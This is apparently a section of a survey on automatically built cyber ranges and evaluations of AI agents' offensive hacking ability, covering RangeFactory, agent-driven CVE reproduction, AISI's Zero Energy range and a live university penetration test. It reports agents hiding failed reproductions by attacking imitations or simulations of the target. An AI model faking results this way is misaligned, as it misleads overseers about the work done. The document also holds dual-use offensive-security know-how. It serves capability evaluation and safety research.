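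ScenarioForge's build times cannot be compared with the 30 person-months that experts spent on the 2025 defence exercise, because the 12 minutes cover only the computer's share of the work and assume a finished catalogue. The experts had to find suitable attacks, set up the tools to control them and fit everything into a believable story. ScenarioForge can take over some of the assembly, but its researchers did not measure how much of an expert's time it saves.

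## RangeFactory: joining single vulnerabilities into networks

RangeFactory builds cyber ranges by joining practice environments, each containing one known vulnerability, into networks. Jiang, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, describe it in an August 2026 paper, *RangeFactory*. Unlike ScenarioForge, RangeFactory does not start from a written request, and it keeps a network only after an agent has carried out the whole attack.

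### Where the environments come from

RangeFactory takes its vulnerabilities from Vulhub and CVE-Factory. Vulhub is the community collection of vulnerable containers that Acosta and colleagues also used. In CVE-Factory, agents rebuild a vulnerable program from its CVE entry.

Collections made by hand need constant upkeep. A container's build file usually downloads other software, so the build fails if someone moves or deletes one of the downloads. In *NICE*, Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tried an older tool called vultest and could not reproduce most of its vulnerabilities, because the system images it depended on were no longer available.

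Adding new vulnerabilities by hand is also slow. In 2018 Mu and colleagues had 43 analysts spend more than 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 memory vulnerabilities in Linux. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the analysts reproduced only 54.9%.

Vulnerabilities are hard to rebuild largely because CVE entries, which are meant to tell administrators which software to update, leave out information needed for the task. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* that entries often lack set-up instructions, a working attack and a way to confirm that the attack succeeded.

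### How often agents can rebuild a vulnerability

CVE-GENIE, a system by Ullah and colleagues, divides this work among several language-model agents. They gather the source code and public information, install the vulnerable version, and write an attack and a verifier. At most stages, a second agent criticises the result.

Later systems use other safeguards and divide the work differently. In *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent that builds the environment cannot see the tests, so it cannot fake the expected results. NICE requires its agent to prove success with checks from a fixed list. TAILOR, described in *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), handles web applications separately and first creates the accounts and records that an attack depends on.

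Two other studies tested general-purpose agents without such a system. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the source code and a description of the flaw. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave them only a CVE number and used flaws in firmware, the built-in software of devices such as routers.

| System or study | Date | Vulnerabilities attempted | Reproduced |
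|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | September 2025 | 841 with public source code | 51% |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues, best agent | October 2025 | 80 in web applications | 22.5% |
| CVE-Factory | February 2026 | 554 recent ones, screened for feasibility | 56% |
| NICE | June 2026 | 110 on Linux with a public attack | 54.5% |
| TAILOR | September 2026 | 200, mostly in web applications | 56% |
| ReproBench | September 2026 | 30 in firmware, with five models each | 5.3% |

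The specialised systems all reproduced about half of their vulnerabilities, but the samples differ too much to conclude that progress has stopped. TAILOR's sample, for example, included 79 vulnerabilities that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce, and TAILOR reproduced 34 of them. CVE-Factory reproduced 56% of the vulnerabilities it attempted. Its paper reports 66.2% because it leaves out cases that Luo, Zhang and colleagues considered impossible to reproduce.

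Rebuilding vulnerabilities with agents is cheap compared with expert labour. NICE spent an average of $0.73 per vulnerability, CVE-GENIE $2.77 and TAILOR $2.79. In a test on vulnerabilities that experts had already rebuilt, CVE-Factory took an average of 48 minutes, while experts report needing 5 to 24 hours.

Installing the software is usually harder than attacking it. Of TAILOR's 88 failures, 59% happened while it was building the environment. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the vulnerabilities in software libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. A library often needs just one installation command, while a web application may need a database, several connected services and a logged-in user before its flaw has any effect. In Liu, Zhao and colleagues' study, 70% of the attack scripts written by the best overall agent ran without errors, but only 21% triggered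 the vulnerability.

When the real program is hard to install, agents also often disguise the failure by writing a small imitation that contains the flaw and attacking that instead. CVE-Factory reported 499 successes, but 187 of them failed a manual check. Imitations accounted for 94 of these failures, although in 42 cases the original software was unavailable. In ReproBench, agents substituted a simulation for the real target in 45.3% of runs.

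An imitation of a vulnerable product would undermine a cyber range, because an agent that broke into it would not have shown that it could break into the real one. Stricter checking can catch many imitations. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that CVE-Factory's later agents tended to accept an earlier agent's excuse for using an imitation, such as the original program being too complex. They then told a separate model to ignore such excuses, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 500 vulnerabilities. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark that also has coding agents rebuild old vulnerabilities, keeps a case only if it passes two automatic checks.

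### Why two working environments may fail in sequence

Each attack in a chain must give the attacker whatever the next one requires, which Jiang and colleagues call a capability dependency. Suppose an attack on a public web server only lets the attacker read files, and the next machine is also vulnerable but accepts connections only from inside the network. Reading files does not let the attacker send traffic from the web server, so the second machine stays out of reach.

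A runtime dependency is a condition that must hold for an attack to run from its new position. The first attack might give the attacker full control of the web server, but the second might still fail because the server lacks a necessary tool. The second might also fail because it needs its target to open a connection back to the attacker, which the network's rules forbid.

Software can compare capabilities before it starts any machines. It can also detect some runtime conflicts from the network plan, but others appear only when the machines run together. In *RangeFactory*, the researchers measured how much each kind of information helps by composing 200 networks with each of four methods:

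| How the vulnerabilities were matched | Machines and services ready | Whole attack completed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| By their published descriptions | 91.0% | 13.5% |
| By capability | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| By capability and known runtime needs | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Tested capabilities make the largest difference in joining vulnerabilities into a network, and published descriptions are a poor guide to which vulnerabilities fit together. Skandylas and Asplund's generator needs people to write down what access each vulnerability requires and gives. RangeFactory has agents carry out the attacks to find this out.

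### Characterise, compose, validate

In the first stage, RangeFactory characterises each vulnerability by itself. An agent attacks the environment with the help of public material about the flaw, and a verifier checks the result against an objective hidden from the agent. A second agent then uses the captured machine to test what an attacker could do next. It looks for six abilities:

- running commands
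- reading files
- writing files
- sending traffic from the machine's place in the network
- finding login details
- logging in with them.

The planning software uses only abilities that a test has confirmed, not those the model merely inferred. It also tracks which account has each ability, since an ordinary user's access to files may be much narrower than an administrator's. The paper calls the resulting reusable unit a CVE Capability Atom. It contains the environment, the access the attack needs, the abilities the attack gives and a guide to the attack that worked.

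The second stage combines units into a network. One agent turns public descriptions of company networks into templates with three tiers, such as an internet-facing zone, an internal application network and a data network. Each tier has one place for a vulnerable machine. The template also contains ordinary background machines, which an attacker may waste time investigating.

A component called the composer fills the three places in order. It keeps a record of the machines the attacker would control at each point, along with the abilities, login details and reachable services that come with them. It adds a unit only if that record meets all the unit's requirements. When no unit fits, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Like Skandylas and Asplund's locks and keys, this ensures that the attacker always has what the next step needs.

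In the validation stage, RangeFactory starts the network, checks its services and connections, and gives an agent the guides to the three separate attacks. The agent has 300 turns and one hour to adapt them to the new network and reach a hidden objective on each machine in the right order.

If the attack fails, another agent reads the record to find the cause. If the attacking agent made a mistake, it gets advice and tries again. If two units conflict, the system discards the network and stores a note of the conflict for the composer.

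Both kinds of feedback helped in the trial of 200 networks. The researchers attributed 77 failures to the attacking agent. Retries succeeded 31 times when the agent received advice, compared with 14 times when it had 100 more turns but no advice. The researchers traced another 24 failures to conflicts between units. In the next batch, 21 of these conflicts recurred without the stored notes, compared with eight with the notes.

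The same trial is good evidence for testing each network by carrying out the whole attack. Of the 200 networks, 190 passed the readiness checks, but an agent completed the attack in only 120, so more than a third of those that passed had no demonstrated attack route.

### From 257 environments to 1,148 ranges

| Stage | Started with | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterise | 257 environments | 239 units | 93.0% |
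| Compose | 23,789 proposals | 1,840 candidate ranges | 7.7% |
| Validate | 1,840 candidate ranges | 1,148 ranges | 62.4% |

The 18 environments lost in the first stage had missing files or behaved inconsistently. The 239 remaining units cover 122 products, with vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2026.

The composition stage discards the most proposals, before any machine starts. This early filtering matters because 239 units can form about 13.5 million ordered sequences of three. The first validation pass took an average of 16.2 minutes per candidate, or about 497 machine-hours for all 1,840 candidates, which is 26 minutes for each range kept. At the same rate, deploying every proposal would have taken more than 6,400 machine-hours. These figures exclude the characterisation stage, whose results RangeFactory can reuse in many networks.

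The 1,148 ranges contain 287 different attack chains. Each chain appears at four network sizes and keeps its three vulnerabilities while the background machines change, so the number of distinct problems is closer to 287.

The total of 1,148 ranges is exactly four times 287, which is odd. The candidates were 460 chains, each at four sizes, and every chain seems to have passed at all four or at none. Agents often fail once and succeed on a retry, so some chains should have passed at only two or three sizes. If the researchers dropped those chains, more than 1,148 ranges worked, and the benchmark contains only chains that the agent could complete at all four sizes.

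Jiang and colleagues had a random sample of 150 accepted ranges audited. In 146, the vulnerability still behaved as it did in its original environment. In 142, the unit's description of the access required and gained matched what happened during the attack. If the sample is typical, about 60 of the 1,148 ranges have an inaccurate description, although an agent completed the attack in all of them. The audit does not rule out easier attack routes that nobody planned.

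### How far agents got

The researchers turned the ranges into a benchmark called RangeBench and tested four models on it. Each model had one attempt per range at each level of information, again with 300 turns and one hour, but without the attack guides. The table gives the results when agents were told which services to target and which vulnerabilities those services had. The second-machine figures for the last three models are derived from the average progress reported in the paper.

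| Model | Took the entry machine | Took the second machine | Finished the path | Failed after taking the entry machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 64.2% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | about 50% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | about 45% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | about 31% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The last column shows the share of runs that took over the entry machine but did not finish the path, which ranges from 24.5% to 47.0%. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". The gap confirms that success on one machine is a poor measure of success in a network.

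Every model did better on later machines than on the entry machine, so the gap does not show that later machines were harder to take. Kimi-K3 took the entry machine in 74% of runs, and from there it took each further machine about 87% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate rose from 44% on the first machine to about 70% on the second and 76% on the third.

One likely reason is that the runs that got past the entry machine were disproportionately on easier chains. The paper acknowledges that researchers would have to start every agent from the same captured machine to separate the difficulty of later attacks from the difficulty of keeping track of a long attack.

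GPT-5.6-Luna stopped after a median of 27 minutes, while the other models ran for 45 to 49. The benchmark counts refusals and early endings as failures, so GPT-5.6-Luna's low score may reflect safeguards or a tendency to stop early as well as a lack of skill.

### What information and network size changed

The amount of information given to agents mattered much more than the choice of model. At the lowest level, agents received only the entry address and the goal. The middle level added a map of the network. The highest level added the target services, their vulnerabilities and any login details the route required.

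| Share of attacks completed | Address and goal | Map added | Targets, vulnerabilities and logins added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

A penetration tester normally has to find the weaknesses, so the first two columns are closer to real work than the headline scores. The third column also supplies the kind of login details that earlier agents often forgot. Because the vulnerabilities are public, naming them may also help a model recall an attack from its training data. The experiment added all this information at once, so it cannot show which part helped most.

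Network size had a smaller effect on success. Each model's success rate fell by roughly ten percentage points from the smallest networks, with about seven visible machines, to the largest, with about 50. The number of tool calls rose by 51–74%, and the time taken rose by 71–84%.

Part of that fall may come from the one-hour time limit. On the largest networks, the median run took 57 minutes for Kimi-K3, 60 for GLM-5.2 and 64 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where the longer times include delays that don't count toward the limit. With two hours, the agents' performance might have fallen less. But the researchers tested the effect of network size only with agents that already knew their targets, and performance might have fallen more for an agent that had to search all 50 machines.

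The paper gives a margin of eight points either side of each model's score, based on 287 independent chains across the 1,148 ranges and one attempt at each range. Its similarly cautious calculation for differences does not establish that network size affects scores, or that models with neighbouring scores differ. However, all four models did worse as networks grew, so size probably does have an effect.

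GPT-5.6-Luna's scores at the four sizes average 24.1%, but its overall score is 23.5%. The two should agree apart from rounding, since each size has the same number of ranges.

### When an agent decides which ranges to keep

RangeFactory accepts a range only if its own agent, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, can complete the attack. A rejected range may be impossible, or it may have been too hard for that agent. Jiang and colleagues therefore had Kimi-K3 retry 150 rejected ranges under the same conditions, and it completed 12 of them. At that rate, changing the model could recover about 55 of the 692 rejected ranges, and a skilled person might recover more.

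This selection starts well before validation. The programs from CVE-Factory were ones that agents had already managed to rebuild, and another agent then had to attack each environment before it could become a unit. Each filter tends to remove vulnerabilities that agents find difficult, so scores on RangeBench are likely to be higher than on similar networks chosen without an agent's help.

The bias is smaller than if the validating agent had worked unaided, because that agent had a guide to every attack. The tested agents had no such guide, so a range could pass validation and still be very hard for them. Even when told what to target, the best model failed in 44% of the ranges.

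A benchmark filtered by one model may also favour that model. Jiang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V4-Pro came only third, which makes a large advantage unlikely. It could still have gained a few points, and it led fourth place by only 12.7. Validating the ranges with several models and some human testers would reduce both problems.

### The networks it cannot build

All the ranges come from five templates and have three tiers, with one vulnerable machine in each tier and a single planned path through them. In a company network, an attacker may have several partial routes and need to combine what each one yields. RangeBench has background machines to distract an agent, but no planned branches of that kind. Every range also has a planted route, so the results do not show how an agent would behave in a range without one.

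RangeFactory's machines are Linux containers with publicly known vulnerabilities. As with ScenarioForge, this rules out Active Directory networks such as GOAD. It also rules out the systems that manage accounts in cloud services. The problem begins with the supply of environments, since TAILOR and NICE are also limited to Linux.

In advance, people also selected the two sources, set the rules for which vulnerabilities qualified, picked the descriptions of company networks and defined the six abilities. They also wrote reusable adapters, small pieces of software that set a hidden objective or test for an ability. A vulnerability with a new kind of effect needs a new adapter. The researchers did not record how long this preparation took, so the total saving in human work is unknown. Their evidence supports only the claim that, once the preparation was complete, nobody had to choose the vulnerabilities,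 set up the machines or judge the result for each range.

### Attack records as training data

RangeFactory also produces detailed records of attacks, which developers could use to train agents. Jiang and colleagues kept the successful guided attack from each range and had Kimi-K3 make four more attempts without the guide. After they removed damaged and duplicate records, 5,541 remained.

In about half of the records the agent completed the attack, in 20% it made partial progress and in 30% it made none. The researchers deliberately kept the failed attacks. The verifier marks the turn at which an agent reached each objective, so a developer can compare a failed attack with a successful one on the same network and see where they diverged.

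RangeFactory did not train a model on the records. The best evidence that such data can help comes from CVE-Factory. Luo, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 repair vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 generated environments, then trained the much weaker Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 records of that work. Its score rose from 5.3% to 35.8% on a repair benchmark built with CVE-Factory, and from 5.7% to 23.6% on one that experts built by hand. The second result matters more because it shows that the training also helped on tasks CVE-Factory had not generated.

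Those records concern repairs to single programs, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks across a network. Anyone who trains on RangeFactory's records will also need different ranges for testing, because the records come from the same 1,148 ranges as RangeBench. Records that teach an agent to finish an authorised test could also help a criminal's agent. The researchers plan to release the complete records and attack guides only for research, under controlled access.

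## Zero Energy: the UK AI Security Institute's hand-built ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models before and after release, has experts build its cyber ranges by hand, a few at a time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the hardest of these ranges in every completed run, without human help.

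Every range described above had a planted route, including all 1,148 from RangeFactory. Zero Energy had none, and its designers tried to make it secure. It therefore provides the best evidence so far that an agent can work out a long attack by itself, although the network was small and nobody was defending it.

### From puzzles to ranges

AISI has measured models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning chatbots, then with capture-the-flag challenges and later with ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute often has only a short time with a model before its release, so it wanted tests that a program could run and mark. Capture-the-flag challenges suit this because the program only has to compare the submitted flag with the correct one.

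AISI commissioned its own puzzles before it adapted public ones. Hundreds of people may have tried each public puzzle in a competition, and their results provide a human baseline, but players also post the solutions online. To get a baseline for a private puzzle, AISI has to find people to attempt it.

Ghanem mainly complained that puzzles leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Most run only on Linux. At best, they have a handful of containers that can all reach one another, so a quick scan reveals the whole network. They rarely include false leads or long stretches of reconnaissance. These bore human players, but he thought they were a likely bottleneck for models. Puzzles also seldom include monitoring, so an agent faces no penalty for conspicuous activity.

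Puzzles were also becoming too easy. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Drawing on tests by the research organisation RAND, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* warns that puzzles may be close to saturation, when the best models all score so highly that a test can no longer separate them.

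### Why ranges take so much expert work

AISI runs its ranges as virtual machines nested inside a larger virtual system on its own servers. This lets the designers mix operating systems, separate parts of the network with firewalls and install monitoring tools. Containers would have been simpler, but Ghanem said they would have made it hard to include Windows machines and realistic monitoring.

The clues in a range also have to fit together. For example, a document on one machine might describe the layout of a distant part of the network, and the agent has to find the document and later recognise its use. Ghanem argued that ranges assembled by programs from a stock of weaknesses tend to lack this coherence, because it requires someone to design the network as a whole.

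Few people have all the necessary skills, and Ghanem said many of those who do are busy defending real networks, which he considered a better use of their time. Existing ranges did not suit AISI either, because some came from research on older kinds of AI, and others were designed to teach people about one weakness at a time and gave them few chances to make mistakes.

AISI therefore got help from SpecterOps, a US security company, with Zero Energy and its earlier ranges. SpecterOps says in *Cyber Ranges for AI* that its designers carry out such attacks in clients' networks and base the scenarios on that work. It also says that long attacks across company networks are an area "where current models struggle". SpecterOps has an interest in saying this because it sells these ranges, and the claim looks out of date given the Zero Energy results.

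### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. The planted route has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

The institute's 2026 paper on multi-step attack scenarios measured how far agents progressed along routes of this kind. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from The Last Ones, describes the method. The 32 steps in The Last Ones form nine milestones, and an agent gets credit for each milestone it reaches even if it never finishes. Each model had five independent runs, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The scaffold was a standard agent loop with common security tools, and the software condensed conversations that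 grew too long.

Results on this range depend on the token budget. AISI found that models kept making progress up to the largest budget it tried, so a model limited to 10 million tokens may look weaker than it is.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of passing each one, including retries, to complete the range three times in ten.

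AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

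AISI presents these results as a sign that a model can improve notably between versions. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence, since a difference that size could easily arise by chance in ten attempts. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence.

Neither range had active defenders, and neither penalized an agent for setting off alerts. AISI said in April that it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It repeated this in May, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI planned to move on to hardened ranges with monitoring and a live response to attacks. Zero Energy is hardened but does not include a live response.

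### Planted and unplanted routes

Results are easier to interpret when the designers have planted a route through the range. They know that the range has a solution, so they can attribute a failure to the agent or its budget. They can also divide the route into steps, estimate how long a person would take and give credit for partial progress. Opus 4.6 never finished the range, but its average of 16 steps still showed how far it got.

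The drawback is that the designers have done some of the attacker's thinking by choosing the network's weaknesses and making sure that one led to the next. An agent that assumes there is a way in will be right, and it may get far by trying familiar techniques until one works. SpecterOps describes its own scenarios as "greatest hits" from its work for clients.

When nobody has planted an attack route, success is stronger evidence of an agent's ability, but failure is harder to interpret. Before any model had solved Zero Energy, a failed run could have meant that the agent wasn't capable enough or that the network had no exploitable weakness. The designers also had no list of steps to measure progress against.

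Memorisation is also much less of a concern when the designers did not plant the route, because a model cannot have learned the solution to a new, private network if nobody has found one.

### Building Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the work included threat modelling, in which designers try to predict how an attacker would proceed.

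The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests, which are separately administered groups of domains, while GOAD has two. The company uses one forest for general business, one for managing the network and one for research.

Zero Energy's defences include single sign-on and a separate workstation for the most sensitive administrative work. Its machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic. They also run endpoint protection software, which looks for suspicious activity on each machine and can block it.

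Each agent started on a machine with common security tools and network access, but no login details for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research domain. It had to prove this by recovering the stored, scrambled form of one administrator's password.

AISI gave the agents this objective and nothing else. Agents on RangeFactory's networks did poorly with so little information.

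### Success in every completed run

AISI tested three OpenAI models. The table combines the figures reported by Zorz and Thesis9.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Headlines mostly gave the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long and used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fitted within the token budget for The Last Ones.

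GPT-6.2 Astra solved this network in all 12 runs, which shows that it could do so reliably. With so few runs, though, its true success rate could be as low as about 78% at 95% confidence. A more important limit is that all the runs used the same network, and consistent success on one network is a poor guide to success on another. Incalmo succeeded every time on most of its test networks but never on a few others.

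The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, shows that the range was not trivial. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The improvement is probably not peculiar to Zero Energy, because separate tests by the security company Irregular also found a large difference between the models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra found and exploited several previously unknown weaknesses in real software that Sol did not identify.

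The two Astra models also formed hypotheses about the hardened services and designed experiments to test them. They combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones were inadequate. AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and says it had not seen such behaviour in its ranges before.

These results bear on two of the three obstacles that Deng and colleagues named in February 2026, when they called fully autonomous testing distant. One was devising attacks that nobody has documented, and the Astra models devised new techniques when they met a problem. Another was sustaining a campaign for weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's median run of nearly two days is progress towards that. Zero Energy did not test the third, which was coping with defenders who set traps for the agent.

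### Did the models work alone?

The claim of autonomy is that the models chose and carried out every step themselves after AISI set the goal. Most of the caveats do not weaken this claim, because they concern how Zero Energy differs from other targets, such as a company with cloud services or a security team.

The router misconfiguration limits the claim because it gave the models access to protected internal services that they should have reached only after breaking into external machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

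The results therefore support the claim that the models can move through a hardened network by themselves, but not that they can get into one from outside. The error may also have helped the models more than an ordinary foothold would have, because the exposed machines included domain controllers, the servers that manage accounts and permissions. An attacker who starts on an office computer may have more barriers to cross.

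This error matters less for an internal penetration test, because testers often start inside the network, sometimes with a valid user account. AISI's earlier ranges also assumed that the attacker already had network access, so the error mainly deprived the institute of an additional result it had hoped for.

The narrow goal also left the models less to do by themselves. AISI chose the target and defined success, and the models had to find only one route, whereas a penetration tester has to search everything in scope. Success in 12 out of 12 runs doesn't measure how many other weaknesses the models would have missed.

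Disabling the safeguards has no effect on the claim of autonomy, because safeguards limit what a model will do for a user and AISI wanted to measure what the model can do, but it does affect who could repeat the result. AISI finished its runs with GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released the model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian it released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

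An ordinary customer may therefore get much less help than AISI did. A professional testing firm could get more than an ordinary customer, because OpenAI offers approved security users a version that refuses fewer requests but is still monitored. Either version might perform differently from the unrestricted model.

### Would it work in a real company?

The most serious reason for doubt is that no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to the attack, although Zero Energy's endpoint protection could react automatically. In a real company, a security team might disconnect a captured machine or change a stolen password. Such a team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, though the fastest run could have finished overnight.

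There is little evidence on how much active defence would help. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI defenders that stopped an older model, but in one network the defenders succeeded only by cutting off every server. Real defenders may also miss an attack. AISI says its results do not show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause damage on a live network.

This caveat applies more to criminals than to authorised testers, because the client in an ordinary penetration test knows about the test and has no reason to stop it. But hours of experiments on important servers could bring one down, which would matter far more in a working company than in a range that AISI can rebuild.

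Zero Energy also lacked some technical protections. AISI turned off a group of Windows features that includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the machine, because they did not work well inside nested virtual machines. Nesting lets AISI run realistic Windows networks, but losing these features made this one less realistic. The attack's goal was an administrator's password data, so Credential Guard could have mattered, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published results.

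The software updates also dated from before September 2026, at least two months before the November test. Later updates might have closed some of the routes. This is a smaller problem than the missing protections, since real companies do not always install updates at once.

AISI also notes that Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services. Most organisations now rely on outside companies to manage logins and other important systems, so success on a network that runs entirely on its own machines may not carry over to them. In a separate experiment, though, AISI found that a model could work out a five-step attack through a cloud misconfiguration for under £150 in tokens. The attack would have let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data.

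It is unclear whether a larger network would be harder to attack. The agent would have more to search, and the RangeBench results suggest that this lowers success rates somewhat. But a real network would also have more ways in, through old systems and employees who make mistakes. Zero Energy had neither. Its designers secured a new network with expert advice, which many companies have never had the chance to do.

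The test was also harder for the models because AISI kept internet access off throughout, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. This differed from its July 2026 test, in which a model attacked a real software project. AISI says that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could improve the results, and therefore calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

Some of these caveats suggest that the results overstate how well models would do against real companies, and others suggest that they understate it, so the results cannot be turned into a real-world success rate. They do support the narrower conclusion that standard security practices may not stop a model that has access to the internal network and meets no active response. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) states that the progress of frontier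 models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Five months to build, 15 hours to solve

AISI needed five months to prepare a test that GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved in 15.4 hours for $168. At that price, all 12 runs would have cost about $2,000 in model fees. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the models "blew through" the new tests on the first attempt.

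Some news coverage took this to mean that AI did five months of human work in five hours. As Thesis9 points out, the five months went into building the test and the five hours into passing it. The designers had to install and connect every machine and secure the whole network, while an attacker needed to find only one way through. Neither figure shows how long a skilled human attacker would take. A team might also reuse much of the range in later tests, whereas the work of solving it must be repeated in every run.

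The comparison is still useful for planning evaluations. AISI says the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone has been doubling "on the order of months, not years". A range that takes five months to build can therefore be out of date when it opens, even if its designers initially judged the difficulty correctly. They have to design for models that do not exist yet, and AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year.

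The lack of a planted route adds to this problem. Models made visible progress through The Last Ones before any finished it, so AISI could anticipate the first completion. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The range can no longer separate the strongest models by whether they succeed, and AISI had little warning of this.

This network can still distinguish models by speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost less than half as much per solution. These measures matter in practice, since a company might repeat a $168 test every week but run a much more expensive one only occasionally. They are less informative about new abilities, because a model could become faster on this network without being able to attack a more difficult one.

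AISI can also make the existing range harder. It plans to test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold, which will show how much the misconfiguration helped. It could also restore the missing Windows protections, if it can get them to work. AISI plans to test models from other companies too, which is necessary to tell whether the Astra models are unusual.

Adding active defenders would be the most valuable change and probably the most difficult. RAND recommends it for all future tests of this kind. A human security team would be expensive to employ for 12 runs that each last most of a day, and its members would learn from one run to the next. AI defenders would be cheaper and more consistent, but a score against them would depend on the defending model as well as the attacker. The designers would also have to account for the disruption the defence causes,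 so that shutting down the whole company did not count as a success.

Another option is to use real software, as Irregular does, so that nobody has to plant weaknesses. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown weaknesses in a widely used database system and in mobile devices, among other products. But the evaluators have to report each weakness to the software's maker and keep the details private until it is fixed, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Most such tests also cover one product at a time, so they would complement a range like Zero Energy without replacing it.

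Automatic construction could supply many more networks, but RangeFactory keeps only those that an existing agent can complete, so it is a poor source of tests for abilities that no agent has yet shown. To test those abilities, AISI still needs the scarce experts Ghanem described, and they must be able to secure a network well enough that the next model fails.

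## ARTEMIS: agents and professionals on a live network

Lin, Jones and colleagues tested agents on a live university network (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). An agent that crashes a server there disrupts teaching and research, whereas the Zero Energy network had no real users and AISI could rebuild it after a bad run. The researchers gave the same job to ten hired professional testers and several agents, including their own, ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

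Nobody had planted an attack route or hidden strings in the network for testers to find, and nobody knew how many weaknesses it contained. The researchers therefore had to judge each reported finding on its merits, as a client would.

### The network and the testers

*Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) describes a test on Stanford University's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, seven open to the internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. Most of the machines ran Unix-based systems. The university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month and set deadlines for fixing them.

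Every tester and agent received an account with a student's permissions, so the exercise resembled an internal test more than an attack by an outsider. Their task was to find, exploit and document as many vulnerabilities as possible, with no single machine or file as the goal.

The researchers paid each tester a flat $2,000, gave them access for four days, and asked for about ten hours of work in that time. Most held professional certifications, and several had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only what it found in the first ten.

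### What the university needed before it could agree

The legal basis for the testing was the university's vulnerability disclosure policy, which protects people who look for flaws in good faith and forbids destructive actions. An ethics board approved the study, and the testers consented to having their screens recorded.

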